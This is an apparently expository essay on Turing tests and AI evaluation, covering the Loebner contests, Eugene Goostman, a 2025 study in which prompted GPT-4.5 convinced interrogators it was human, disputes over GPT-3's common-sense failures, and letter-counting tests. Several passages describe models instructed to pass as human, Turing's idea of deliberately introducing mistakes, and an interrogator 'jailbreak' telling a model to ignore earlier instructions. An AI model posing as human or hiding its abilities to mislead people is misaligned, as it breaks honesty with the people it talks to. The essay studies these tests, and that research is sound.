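Hutchens predicted that the contest would never attract a serious entry, but a team of about ten programmers won it the next year. Many of them were from Sheffield University, and Yorick Wilks, a prominent AI professor there, helped them. Their program, Catherine, also had a scripted life, including a birthplace in Bedfordshire and a job at an astrological magazine, and it tended to steer new acquaintances towards current events. The *Salon* writer, now a judge, recalled that another judge asked every program whether it had learned to drive with a stick shift or an automatic. She did not want to trick the programs, even though the new rules gave judges the freedom that Dennett had wanted for them.

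### Springs and airfoils

Before HeX was written, Shieber had argued that the contest would keep rewarding tricks however the committee adjusted its rules. He compared the contest with the Kremer prize, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. A team led by Paul MacCready won it in 1977. Shieber thought the Kremer prize succeeded because its purpose was clear and the task lay just beyond the technology of the day. Engineers already understood aerodynamics and materials well enough to win without a basic discovery.

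He then imagines a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year to whoever gets highest. A clever man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is not enough time to invent the airfoil, the wing shape that generates lift, so everybody builds bigger springs for the next one. Twenty-five years later, the head of the prize committee announces little progress in human flight. Epstein had similarly said after the 1991 contest that little progress had been made in the 25 years since ELIZA.

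Shieber disagreed with Epstein's conclusion, arguing that the jumps are a poor measure of progress towards flight. Someone who studies birds and anatomy may be bringing flight closer without being able to jump any higher. In the same way, research on language could advance for decades before it produced a program that beat Weintraub's at small talk. Shieber wrote that "bigger springs had prevailed" in the second contest, in 1992, when only three programs entered and Weintraub won with the same strategy under the topic "men vs. women".

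Shieber thought that an easier test would fail as well. Limiting the topic does not help much, since a conversation about Washington, for example, can involve zoos, architecture, crime and food. Limiting the task does make the test easier, but engineers then find shortcuts. He cites the Message Understanding Conferences, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, where researchers tested their language programs on restricted tasks. Over several conferences, the entrants moved from sophisticated methods to spotting keywords and matching templates. He proposed replacing the contest with an occasional award for important discoveries, chosen by experts as Nobel prizes are. Shortcuts could not win such an award, but a sceptic who distrusted the experts would have no result to check.

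Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that he had insisted on an annual contest for this reason. Researchers could take as long as they liked over the airfoil and still have a prize to win. He expected the early winners' weaknesses to encourage others to enter. He added that work on springs might be useful in itself, and mentioned Mozart's complaint in 1781 that riding in an unsprung mail coach had hurt his backside. He also pointed out that people had been discussing Turing's test for decades and nobody had held one.

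The last point is fair, and the first is partly right, since the contest stopped nobody from doing long-term research. But an annual prize of about $2,000 could not pay for such research, and the money and publicity went to programs written for the judges. The publicity led some people to overestimate progress and others to underestimate it. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett, on behalf of the committee, threatened to sue. Epstein thought the same programs showed that the field had hardly moved since ELIZA. The contest supported neither conclusion, because the programs in it mostly used ELIZA's methods.

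Dennett tried to reform the contest. He told *Salon* for *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) that he and a colleague had proposed a qualifying round modelled on the compulsory figures that ice skaters once had to perform. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, for example, or deal with arguments that left a premise unstated. Only those that did well would go on to the conversations. He hoped this would attract the best laboratories, which stayed away because winning took "too much Disney and not enough science". Loebner rejected the plan and Dennett resigned. The article sides with Loebner and suggests that the experts disliked the prize because it drew attention to their broken promises.

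The qualifying round would have made the tricks in HeX much less useful, since a joke does not answer a question about a pronoun. But once developers knew the types of question, they could have prepared for them, as the entrants at the DARPA conferences did.

### What the contests taught about people

Dennett had always expected it to be a long time before anyone learned much about AI from the contest. He told Shieber that they would meanwhile learn "some non-negligible things about social psychology". Shieber doubted even this, because the contest was not a controlled experiment and there was already a large literature on how people behave when they communicate by computer.

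The transcripts were useful as data. Speranza (2015), in *Turing and Grice on rationality*, describes Ayse Saygin's study of conversations from the 1994 to 1999 contests. It found that people responded differently if they knew that computers were involved, as Colby's group had already noticed with PARRY. The judge who was wrong about Clay had a theory that expert knowledge is a sign of a machine, and this theory outweighed everything else in the conversation. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), Dennett calls the contest a "dumbed down version" of Turing's test but credits it with bringing important and unexpected observations to light. Programmers such as Whalen and Hutchens probably used these observations sooner than any psychologist did.

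### The later contests

With open questioning, the programs remained well behind the humans. In the 2001 results, reproduced in University of Miami lecture notes, the two human participants scored 19 and 24. The best program, Richard Wallace's ALICE, scored 14, and the other six scored between 6 and 10. ALICE chose from a very long list of prepared answers and, according to *Salon*, kept no memory of what the user had said earlier. Wallace defended the design by arguing that people do not listen to each other either and mostly repeat stock answers.

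Loebner kept revising the format. In a 2006 letter to *The New Atlantis*, he described the 1991 contest as "rife with errors" and said that the contest did not have each judge compare one program with one person, as Turing had described, until 2004. Mark Halpern, whose article he was criticizing, replied that following Turing's test more closely was no improvement because the test itself was invalid. Loebner, however, had written in a 2003 letter to *Salon* that a program able to pass would probably also do well on other measures of intelligence, which is Dennett's quick-probe assumption.

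The closest result came in 2008, when a program called Elbot convinced three of twelve judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. In 2017 the organizers began to send messages whole instead of one character at a time, so programs no longer had a reason to fake typing errors. The last contest, in 2019, had no human participants for comparison. Members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with seventeen programs they knew were bots. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won for the fifth time, and nobody ever claimed the $100,000 prize.

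## Five-minute Turing tests from Eugene Goostman to GPT-4.5

On June 8, 2014, the University of Reading announced that a computer program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, plays a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov and his colleagues had been developing it since 2001. It came second in the 2008 Loebner contest, and *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?* (Lafsky, 2009) reported that it fooled about 10% of the judges there. The 2014 test took place at the Royal Society in London, where 30 judges each held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (University of Reading, 2014) reported that Eugene convinced 33% of them that it was human, and that a program needed more than 30% to pass.

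The 30% figure comes from Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He was guessing how good computers would be by 2000, and he set no percentage for passing the imitation game. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organized the event, treat the prediction as a pass mark in *Can machines think?* (2015). They have better support in Turing's remark that a machine must take in "a considerable portion" of a jury of non-experts, since a third of the judges might count as a considerable portion.

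However, Eugene convinced only 20% of the judges, which is below the organizers' threshold. Judges could mark each partner as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah reached the figure of a third by counting every judge who did not mark Eugene as a machine. Their notes on those ten conversations show that six judges marked it as human and four were unsure. The judges knew that each pair contained one person and one machine, but four of the six marked both partners as human. Only two marked Eugene as human and the person as a machine.

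### The boy from Odessa

Veselov said the main idea was that a boy of this age could claim to know anything, but nobody would expect him to know everything. Whalen's night cleaner had the same excuse for ignorance, but judges could also forgive a foreign child for misunderstanding plain English. Slate (2014) pointed out that the program lowered the judges' expectations of a coherent conversation by presenting itself as young and foreign. Shieber, the former Loebner referee, objected in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that the program otherwise used ELIZA's old tricks, such as replies triggered by keywords.

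The organizers had also told the judges that some of the hidden people might be children, and asked them to be courteous. This probably made a 13-year-old persona more believable and discouraged blunt questions.

Warwick and Shah defend the character, arguing that any machine imitating a person needs one and that Eugene did not reveal who he was supposed to be in most of the ten conversations. The judges' notes partly support them. Of the six judges who marked Eugene as human, four thought it was a non-native speaker, but only two are recorded as thinking it was a teenager, and another two thought it was an adult. The imperfect English seems to have helped more than the character's age.

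Warwick and Shah think that Eugene's habit of taking over the conversation also mattered. When one judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast, Eugene complained about getting "the third degree" and asked what she did for a living. She said she was an actress and writer, and it offered to read her books if they weren't too tedious. Meanwhile, the judge's other conversation partner, a woman, was describing her own disappointing exam results. The judge marked the woman as a machine and Eugene as a human. Eugene's questions also used up some of the five minutes, and a judge only had time to ask a handful of questions.

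In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried the program online and did not let it steer the conversation. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Eugene said it couldn't make a choice right now. When he asked how many legs a camel has, and how many an ant has, it replied both times, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Aaronson remarked that at 13 he had known that camels have four legs. Eugene also said that a millipede had two, though Chernobyl mutants might have up to five.

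Eugene was more impressive on a subject its makers could expect judges to raise. When Aaronson asked whether it showed anything ELIZA had not, it called ELIZA a breakthrough and later bots "weak parodies".

Aaronson may have used an older version of the program, and he ignored its questions about his job, which a courteous judge would have answered. Still, his questions were the kind Dennett had in mind when he said judges should use their freedom, and the first one was enough to expose the program. Some judges at the Royal Society could have done the same, since one who marked Eugene as human was a robotics expert.

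The organizers reply that they followed Turing's own conditions of five minutes, average interrogators and unrestricted topics. They add that dodging questions is normal human behaviour, and that politicians are good at it. Veselov was more modest than the press release. According to Aaronson, he said there had been "No scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise". People wrote to congratulate the inventor Ray Kurzweil on winning his $20,000 charity bet that a machine would pass by 2029, but he told them the congratulations were premature.

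### GPT-4.5 against real people

Eleven years later, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego ran a much more careful test on large language models. They first reported it in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), and then, with an additional experiment, in a journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

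The researchers recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator saw a split screen, with the witness on one side and an AI system on the other, and could ask both of them anything for up to five minutes. The interrogator then had to choose which one was human, so someone who was only guessing would choose the AI half the time. The software delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so that instant replies would not give it away.

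The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. The basic prompt described the game, summarized recent news, and told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told the model to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and knows about internet culture. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, received only the basic prompt. The researchers included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

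The table gives each system's win rate, which is how often interrogators chose it over the real person.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

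A win rate near 50% could mean that a machine is indistinguishable from a person or that the interrogators did not try. ELIZA's low score makes the second explanation unlikely. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than 50% of the time in both groups, so interrogators could tell the two witnesses apart to some extent but tended to pick the wrong one as the human.

These figures also give reason to distrust the 30% threshold. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both exceeded it overall with the basic prompt, although the students identified them fairly well. ELIZA came within three points of it on Prolific.

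### What the persona prompt changed

The persona prompt, which is part of the harness, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing how the model presented itself. It added no new knowledge or skill, and both prompts included the information about the game and the news. According to the preprint, the character was also supposed to keep replies short and not have broad knowledge of the world.

Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt because it did well in an exploratory study, where they tried five prompts and seven models and took the best combinations into the main experiments. The prompt was therefore optimized for this kind of test, though not for the particular people who then took part. It was also not a set of answers to known questions, and it raised the win rates of two models from different companies.

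Jones and Bergen do not think that the need for a prompt undermines the result. Without instructions, a language model would fail simply by admitting that it is an AI, and developers could train the prompted behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. But they think it matters that the models did badly when told only to seem human. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

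Passing the Turing test can involve hiding an ability. Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic problems, because it would be too accurate. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator." IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* argues that the wrong sum in his sample exchange is therefore probably deliberate.

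Eugene's character excused it for not knowing how many legs an ant has, whereas GPT-4.5 knows this and much more, and needed a character who would not show it. An honest, well-informed machine could fail the test because of its abilities. Turing saw this too, and called it a very strong objection that a machine might think very differently from a person. He answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine could still play the game well. His answer defends a pass as evidence of thinking, but a failure would still show little about whether a machine can think.

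### What the interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk about things like jobs and daily activities in 61% of the games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They asked directly whether a witness was human in 19% and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The most accurate interrogators were those who typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions. Few interrogators did either. Weintraub had also suggested gibberish as a way to expose his own program in 1991. Jones and Bergen caution that the interrogators who thought of these tactics may have been more accurate because they were more skilful in other ways.

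Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. In 2009, Warwick had told Lafsky that the weather and current events were good ways to catch a bot, and Eugene had struggled when a judge asked whether it was raining. But models learn from text about human experience, and Jones and Bergen had included recent news in the prompt. Such questions could also lead judges to mistake people for machines. In the 2008 contest, a journalist took a French librarian for a machine because the librarian had never heard of the American politician Sarah Palin.

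Interrogators most often explained their choices by citing the witness's language, such as a typo (27%), or the flow of the conversation (23%). The explanations that went with correct choices tended to be about how directly a witness handled questions or a witness not knowing something an AI would know. By 2025, ignorance was better evidence of a human than the greater knowledge a skilled interrogator might have looked for in 1950.

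The students asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific participants and were more often right. However, they did better with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions alone does not explain the difference. They may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human witnesses, which let them ask about things like lunch spots.

### Longer games

Five minutes allows only a few exchanges, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. Conversations contained nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The rates for LLaMa and ELIZA were each about ten percentage points lower than in the five-minute games with Prolific participants. Differences of this size could be due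 to chance, or extra time may help people a little. Participants still could not identify either modern model.

Other researchers have changed the test's format as well as its length. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finland, in which each participant was both a judge and a witness and had to ask at least three questions before making a final choice. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real online group discussions from ones a model had written. The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to identify, but found no significant effect of length.

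In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a system built from ten years of one researcher's messages had to imitate that researcher to people who knew them, in conversations of up to ten minutes. Friends and colleagues chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed with a human friend who was also impersonating the researcher, they chose the system in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The game set a topic, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, to keep interrogators from asking questions like what they had given the researcher for a birthday, which would probably have exposed an impostor at once.

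These studies have not yet shown how well determined experts could do in an hour. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them, but testing those people is different from testing recruited specialists who are paid for correct answers and allowed to practise.

### Manner and ability

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a pass by a specially prompted model shows only that AI can be optimized for a very simple version of the test, in which humans do not perform well. Considerable evidence supports this view. The persona prompt made the difference between passing and failing, most interrogators never tested reasoning, and many judged by style. GPT-4o with the basic prompt scored no better than ELIZA, although it can do far more with language, so the score does not measure the ability to understand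 language. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Jones and Bergen answer that a machine might fail for superficial reasons but could not win on tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person talking to the same interrogator. This is partly right, since slang would not have saved a program that thought an ant might have three legs if the interrogator had asked about ants. But if both witnesses can keep up a sensible conversation, which is easy in small talk, the interrogator may well choose between them on manner. The human witnesses were given no persona to play and no prize for being convincing. Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old too.

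Eugene Goostman shows roughly how far a persona can get without much language ability. It convinced six judges out of thirty, in a format that let them call both partners human. GPT-4.5 had much more language ability, but interrogators chose it only 36% of the time when it was given a basic prompt without a persona. With a persona, it won nearly three quarters of its games. The two events are too different for an exact comparison, but GPT-4.5 probably needed its command of language to be competitive and the persona to win most of its games.

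GPT-4.5's ability to talk sensibly with a stranger about almost anything is a real achievement. No program in the Loebner contests could do this, and GPT-4.5's developers did not achieve it by storing answers for judges. It is less clear whether this ability shows intelligence. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and avoids the interrogator's idea of an AI. Those ideas change with experience, so the persona that worked on people who expected an AI to be polite and well informed may work less well on people who have learned to expect slang from one.

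## GPT-3 and the critics' published failures

Most questions in a Turing test come up only once, but anyone can reuse a question that a critic has published, including the company whose machine got it wrong. Newer versions of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT, did well on many published questions that older versions had failed. Between 2020 and 2022, people argued about whether the model had improved or OpenAI had corrected those particular answers.

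### The prompts of August 2020

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted to show that GPT-3 lacked common sense. At the time it simply continued whatever text a user typed, so they wrote the beginnings of little stories and looked at what it added. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, printed six failures, including these:

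- A thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead."
- Someone wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3's solution was to remove the door, cut it in half with a table saw and take away the top half.
- A guest at a party stirs some lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3's reason was that "it kept falling on the floor", and it went on to describe the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

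Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned how people combine words but nothing about the world the words describe. They thought it wrote that the juice drinker died because sentences about being thirsty, smelling nothing and drinking something are often followed by a death. They admitted that GPT-3 got the juice question right when it was worded as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but thought this did not help much, because a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

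OpenAI had not given the critics access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. Their full list, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), contains 157 tests from about 80 prompts, most of which Summers-Stay ran at two settings. They graded 71 answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard for language models, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game handled reasonably. They told researchers not to use the list as a benchmark.

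The list includes successes on two of the three prompts above, which GPT-3 answered differently depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Its answer to the table prompt was to saw the door in half without randomness, and to take the table apart with some. Its answer to the cigarette prompt was the cremation story at the more random setting, and without randomness it was that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis accepted both of the better answers, but readers of the article saw only the failures unless they followed the link to the list. A sensible answer to either prompt from a later version would, on its own, be weak evidence that the model had changed.

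### Gary Smith's overnight corrections

In January 2022 Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, published some GPT-3 mistakes he had found himself. He had asked four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was "That depends. Do you have a TV?" When he asked twice more on March 18, both answers were that it was not safe. GPT-3 also did better on the prompts about the lemonade and the table. Its new solution for the table was to serve dinner in the dining room, which Smith called sensible, although the host in the prompt wants to use the living room.

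Smith had just read OpenAI's statement that about 40 contractors had labelled training data for the model, and in Mind Matters' *The AI Illusion* (2022) he inferred that OpenAI employed them to clean up GPT-3's answers by hand. He then made up some new questions. GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch than an angry cat because boxes are much larger than cats, and that there was no definitive answer to whether he should start a campfire with a match or a bat. Smith predicted to one of his sons that the labellers would soon fix such mistakes. The next day, GPT-3 answered that a box is easier to catch because it doesn't move, and that he should use the match.

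Smith then asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, and GPT-3 again said there was no definitive answer. He took its failure on this related question as confirmation that GPT-3 relied on the labellers. As with "cranberry", though, one wrong answer is weak evidence of a patch for a specific question.

### What the contractors did

OpenAI had indeed hired about 40 contractors, and writing answers was part of their job. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe their work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions instead of just continuing a text. The training had three stages:

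1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some of which the contractors wrote themselves.
2. The contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers from best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. If one answer scores a point higher than another, a contractor should prefer it about 73% of the time.
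3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors did no labelling at this stage.

Most of the prompts came from people using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where OpenAI notified users that it could use their data for training. A critic's question could therefore have reached a contractor, who would have written a good answer. But that answer would have been one example among thousands, and the training changed how the model responded to everything.

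Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, so the benefit extended beyond the prompts used in training. InstructGPT may not have gained common sense, since people can prefer an answer for its manner. Ouyang and colleagues also mention that it could still give "long hedging answers to simple questions", which fairly describes the answers Smith got when he asked about the match and the bat.

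### The denial and a likelier explanation

The statistician Andrew Gelman repeated Smith's conclusion on his blog, under a headline about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's bad answers. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Katyanna Quach, a reporter for The Register, "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers." Smith said he had been mistaken but was still puzzled that GPT-3 had given one answer every time on March 18 and a different one every time on March 19. Gelman changed his headline, added a note calling the post misleading, and suggested that OpenAI might have updated the model without announcing it.

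A reader of Gelman's blog found a better explanation by trying Smith's questions on two versions of the model. The older one, text-davinci-001, gave answers like those Smith got on March 18, and the newer one, text-davinci-002, gave answers like those from March 19. OpenAI had announced the newer version along with some editing features, in a release that the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* dates to March 15. Smith had probably used a different version each day without noticing.

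If so, nobody had corrected the model's answer to the question about the box and the cat, because Smith made the question up on March 18, three days after OpenAI released the newer version. The question was an unplanned sibling test, and the newer version answered it well. This reasoning does not cover the questions Smith had published in January, which OpenAI could have added to its training data before the release. The spokesperson's denial does not cover them either, because it was about people editing answers the model had already generated.

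Other signs also suggested that the model was not repeating stored answers. When another of Gelman's readers asked the campfire question several times, one of the replies was that either a match or a bat would do. On March 19 Smith got a firm answer from GPT-3 that he should not use random numbers to grade his students, but by March 28 its answer was equivocal again, and a correction written by a person should have lasted longer.

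### Alexander reruns the prompts

The blogger Scott Alexander saw improvements like these as a reason to doubt the critics. In *My Bet* (2022), he described a cycle in which Marcus shows that an AI fails at something trivial and argues that the task requires true intelligence, and then a bigger model of the same type does it a year or two later. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had published in January 2020 as failures of its predecessor, GPT-2. It passed between five and seven, depending on how strictly he graded. He scored it four and a half out of six on the prompts from the article by Marcus and Davis.

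Alexander also considered whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. He tried a similar prompt of his own alongside each of the nine older ones and reported that OpenAI had not cheated. This was the right check, but he did not publish his prompts or the model's answers, so readers cannot tell how similar the prompts were or how often the model succeeded. He also did not mention doing the same for the six newer prompts.

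Alexander thought some of the failures were due to poorly worded questions. Marcus had marked GPT-2 wrong for continuing a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, with a claim to speak fluent Spanish. Alexander pointed out that Americans do not tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English, so Spanish was a reasonable guess at the next word. When he wrote a prompt about the person's first language instead, GPT-3 answered English.

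Alexander argued that the published failures were poor evidence of a permanent limit, because each went away within a year or two. He did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong about intelligence. He gave the example of an ELIZA improved so that it no longer greets people mid-conversation, which would be a little less stupid but still have nothing like human intelligence.

### Marcus's reply and the full rerun

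In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he saw no qualitative change and thought the models still had no understanding of the physical or social world. He added that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so it might have added the published examples without outsiders knowing. He also complained that he and Davis had never had proper access. They had tried only about 150 examples through someone else's account, which gave them a good hunch about the model's weaknesses but no guarantee that any one example would hold up.

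Marcus cared whether the same kinds of mistake persisted. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many of them within a day. Davis had already found one in the current GPT-3 by asking when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. The model's answer was nine months, with the explanation that a new cow takes that long to be born. Mistakes like this are evidence that the weakness went beyond the old list, but they do not show how common it was, because Davis was looking for them. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), he called his results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and left out about ten correct answers to one of his stories.

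Davis similarly objected that Alexander had tried only prompts the old model failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022) therefore reran the whole list on text-davinci-002, using 80 prompts at one setting, and reported the results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. The success rate was 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The answers were less bizarre, but some had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly answered that if there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven, but text-davinci-002 answered five.

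The table shows how the answers to the three prompts changed.

| Prompt | August 2020 | Smith, March 2022 | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | You die | Not reported | You take a sip to check the taste | It won't taste great but will probably be fine |
| Table wider than doorway | Saw the door in half, or take the table apart | Serve dinner in the dining room | Remove the table's legs | Turn the table sideways |
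| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | It keeps falling on the floor, or the butt gets stuck in the glass | It makes the lemonade taste worse | The ash makes it more bitter | Ash gets into the lemonade |

Davis's objection to Alexander's sample is strong. Alexander counted four clear successes on the six GPT-3 prompts, but two were the table and lemonade prompts, which the 2020 model had already handled acceptably at its other setting. An unchanged model might have passed one or both on a second try. But Marcus and Davis had also selected for failure when they dropped every prompt that AI Dungeon got right, so their list cannot show how often either version of GPT-3 failed at common sense in general.

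The full rerun is also the best evidence on whether OpenAI was patching the prompts, although Davis and Marcus did not run it for that purpose. The list had been public for almost two years, so if OpenAI had been training the model on corrected answers to it, the model should have passed nearly all of the prompts. It clearly failed 40% of them. OpenAI could have fixed only the six better-known prompts in the article, but people who tried the table prompt in 2022 got three different solutions, and a memorized answer would probably have varied less.

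Contamination is harder to rule out. The article by Marcus and Davis suggested tipping the table on its side or taking its legs off, the same two solutions that GPT-3 gave to Davis and Marcus and to Alexander. The newer version's training data apparently ran to the middle of 2021, so it may have included the article. In another of the article's prompts, Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. The article gave the right ending, which is that he will make her take it back, but when Alexander tried the prompt, GPT-3 wrote that Jack "will like a bottom". If the article was in the training data, it did not help with that prompt, and only a search of the data could show whether it helped with the table.

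Marcus and Alexander exchanged another pair of essays that week. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered the title question with "Probably so." After GPT-4 came out in 2023, someone gave it all the prompts from Alexander's post, told it to keep its answers short, and it got every one right. By then the prompts had been online for years, and Alexander's post had added better answers to several of them. Another user reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. That is better evidence of improvement than the perfect score on the originals, although the sample is very small.

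## Viral questions: counting letters, the car wash and the pelican

Marcus and Davis wrote their prompts for an argument among people who followed AI research. Once ChatGPT had millions of users, ordinary people began to find and share failures too. A viral test is a simple question or task that became popular in this way as a check on whether an AI is intelligent. The most famous is "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" It spread much further than the grape juice story, probably because a child can answer it and nobody can dispute the answer.

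### Why letters are hard to count

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. Most current models use byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this method chooses tokens by how often they occur. A very common word usually gets its own token, while a rare word is split into several.

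GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number. These numbers don't encode spelling, so to count the r's, the model has to have learned that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two. It can learn this only from its training text, for example from pages where people spell words out. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that sixteen ways of writing "strawberry" involve 22 different tokens, because a capital letter, a space or a bracket can change how the tokenizer cuts the word. GPT-4's vocabulary has eleven versions of "apple", and the model has to learn the spelling of each one separately.

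Tokenization makes spelling harder for a model to learn, but it doesn't make counting letters impossible. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) says that models cannot reason over the word at all because they only receive a number. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that this is wrong. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, which for "strawberry" is 1 + 0 + 2. Since a model has a limited number of tokens, it could in principle learn the count for each one and add the counts up.

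Rabe and colleagues tested how much the missing spellings matter by training pairs of small models on the same text. One model in each pair also received information about how every token is spelled. In the largest pair, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. The ordinary model counted two r's in "strawberry", and the model with the spelling information counted three. Even so, that model was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, so it must have had trouble with counting too.

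Larger models show the effect too. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight openly available models count the characters in words. Without a reasoning step, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Length may explain part of the fall, since words with more tokens are usually longer. However, the study also compared English words with random strings, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces. The strings matched the words in length for most tasks. Of 197 comparisons across all tasks, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those.

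The strawberry question was a fair sample of a general weakness when it became famous in 2024. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tried similar questions on 500 randomly chosen words, and every model in the study struggled. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found several small models that did about as well as guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models among them gave the same answer to almost every question, usually "1". A model that always answers "1" is right about every word that contains the letter once, so a correct answer about one word is not much evidence that it can count.

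### Five ways to get to three

A model can correctly count the r's in "strawberry" because it has memorized the answer. In early 2025, users of Google's developer forum looked for signs of this by adding an extra r. In the thread *How many rs in strawberrry*, several versions of Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that the misspelt word had three r's, although it has four. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in steps before it answers, got it right.

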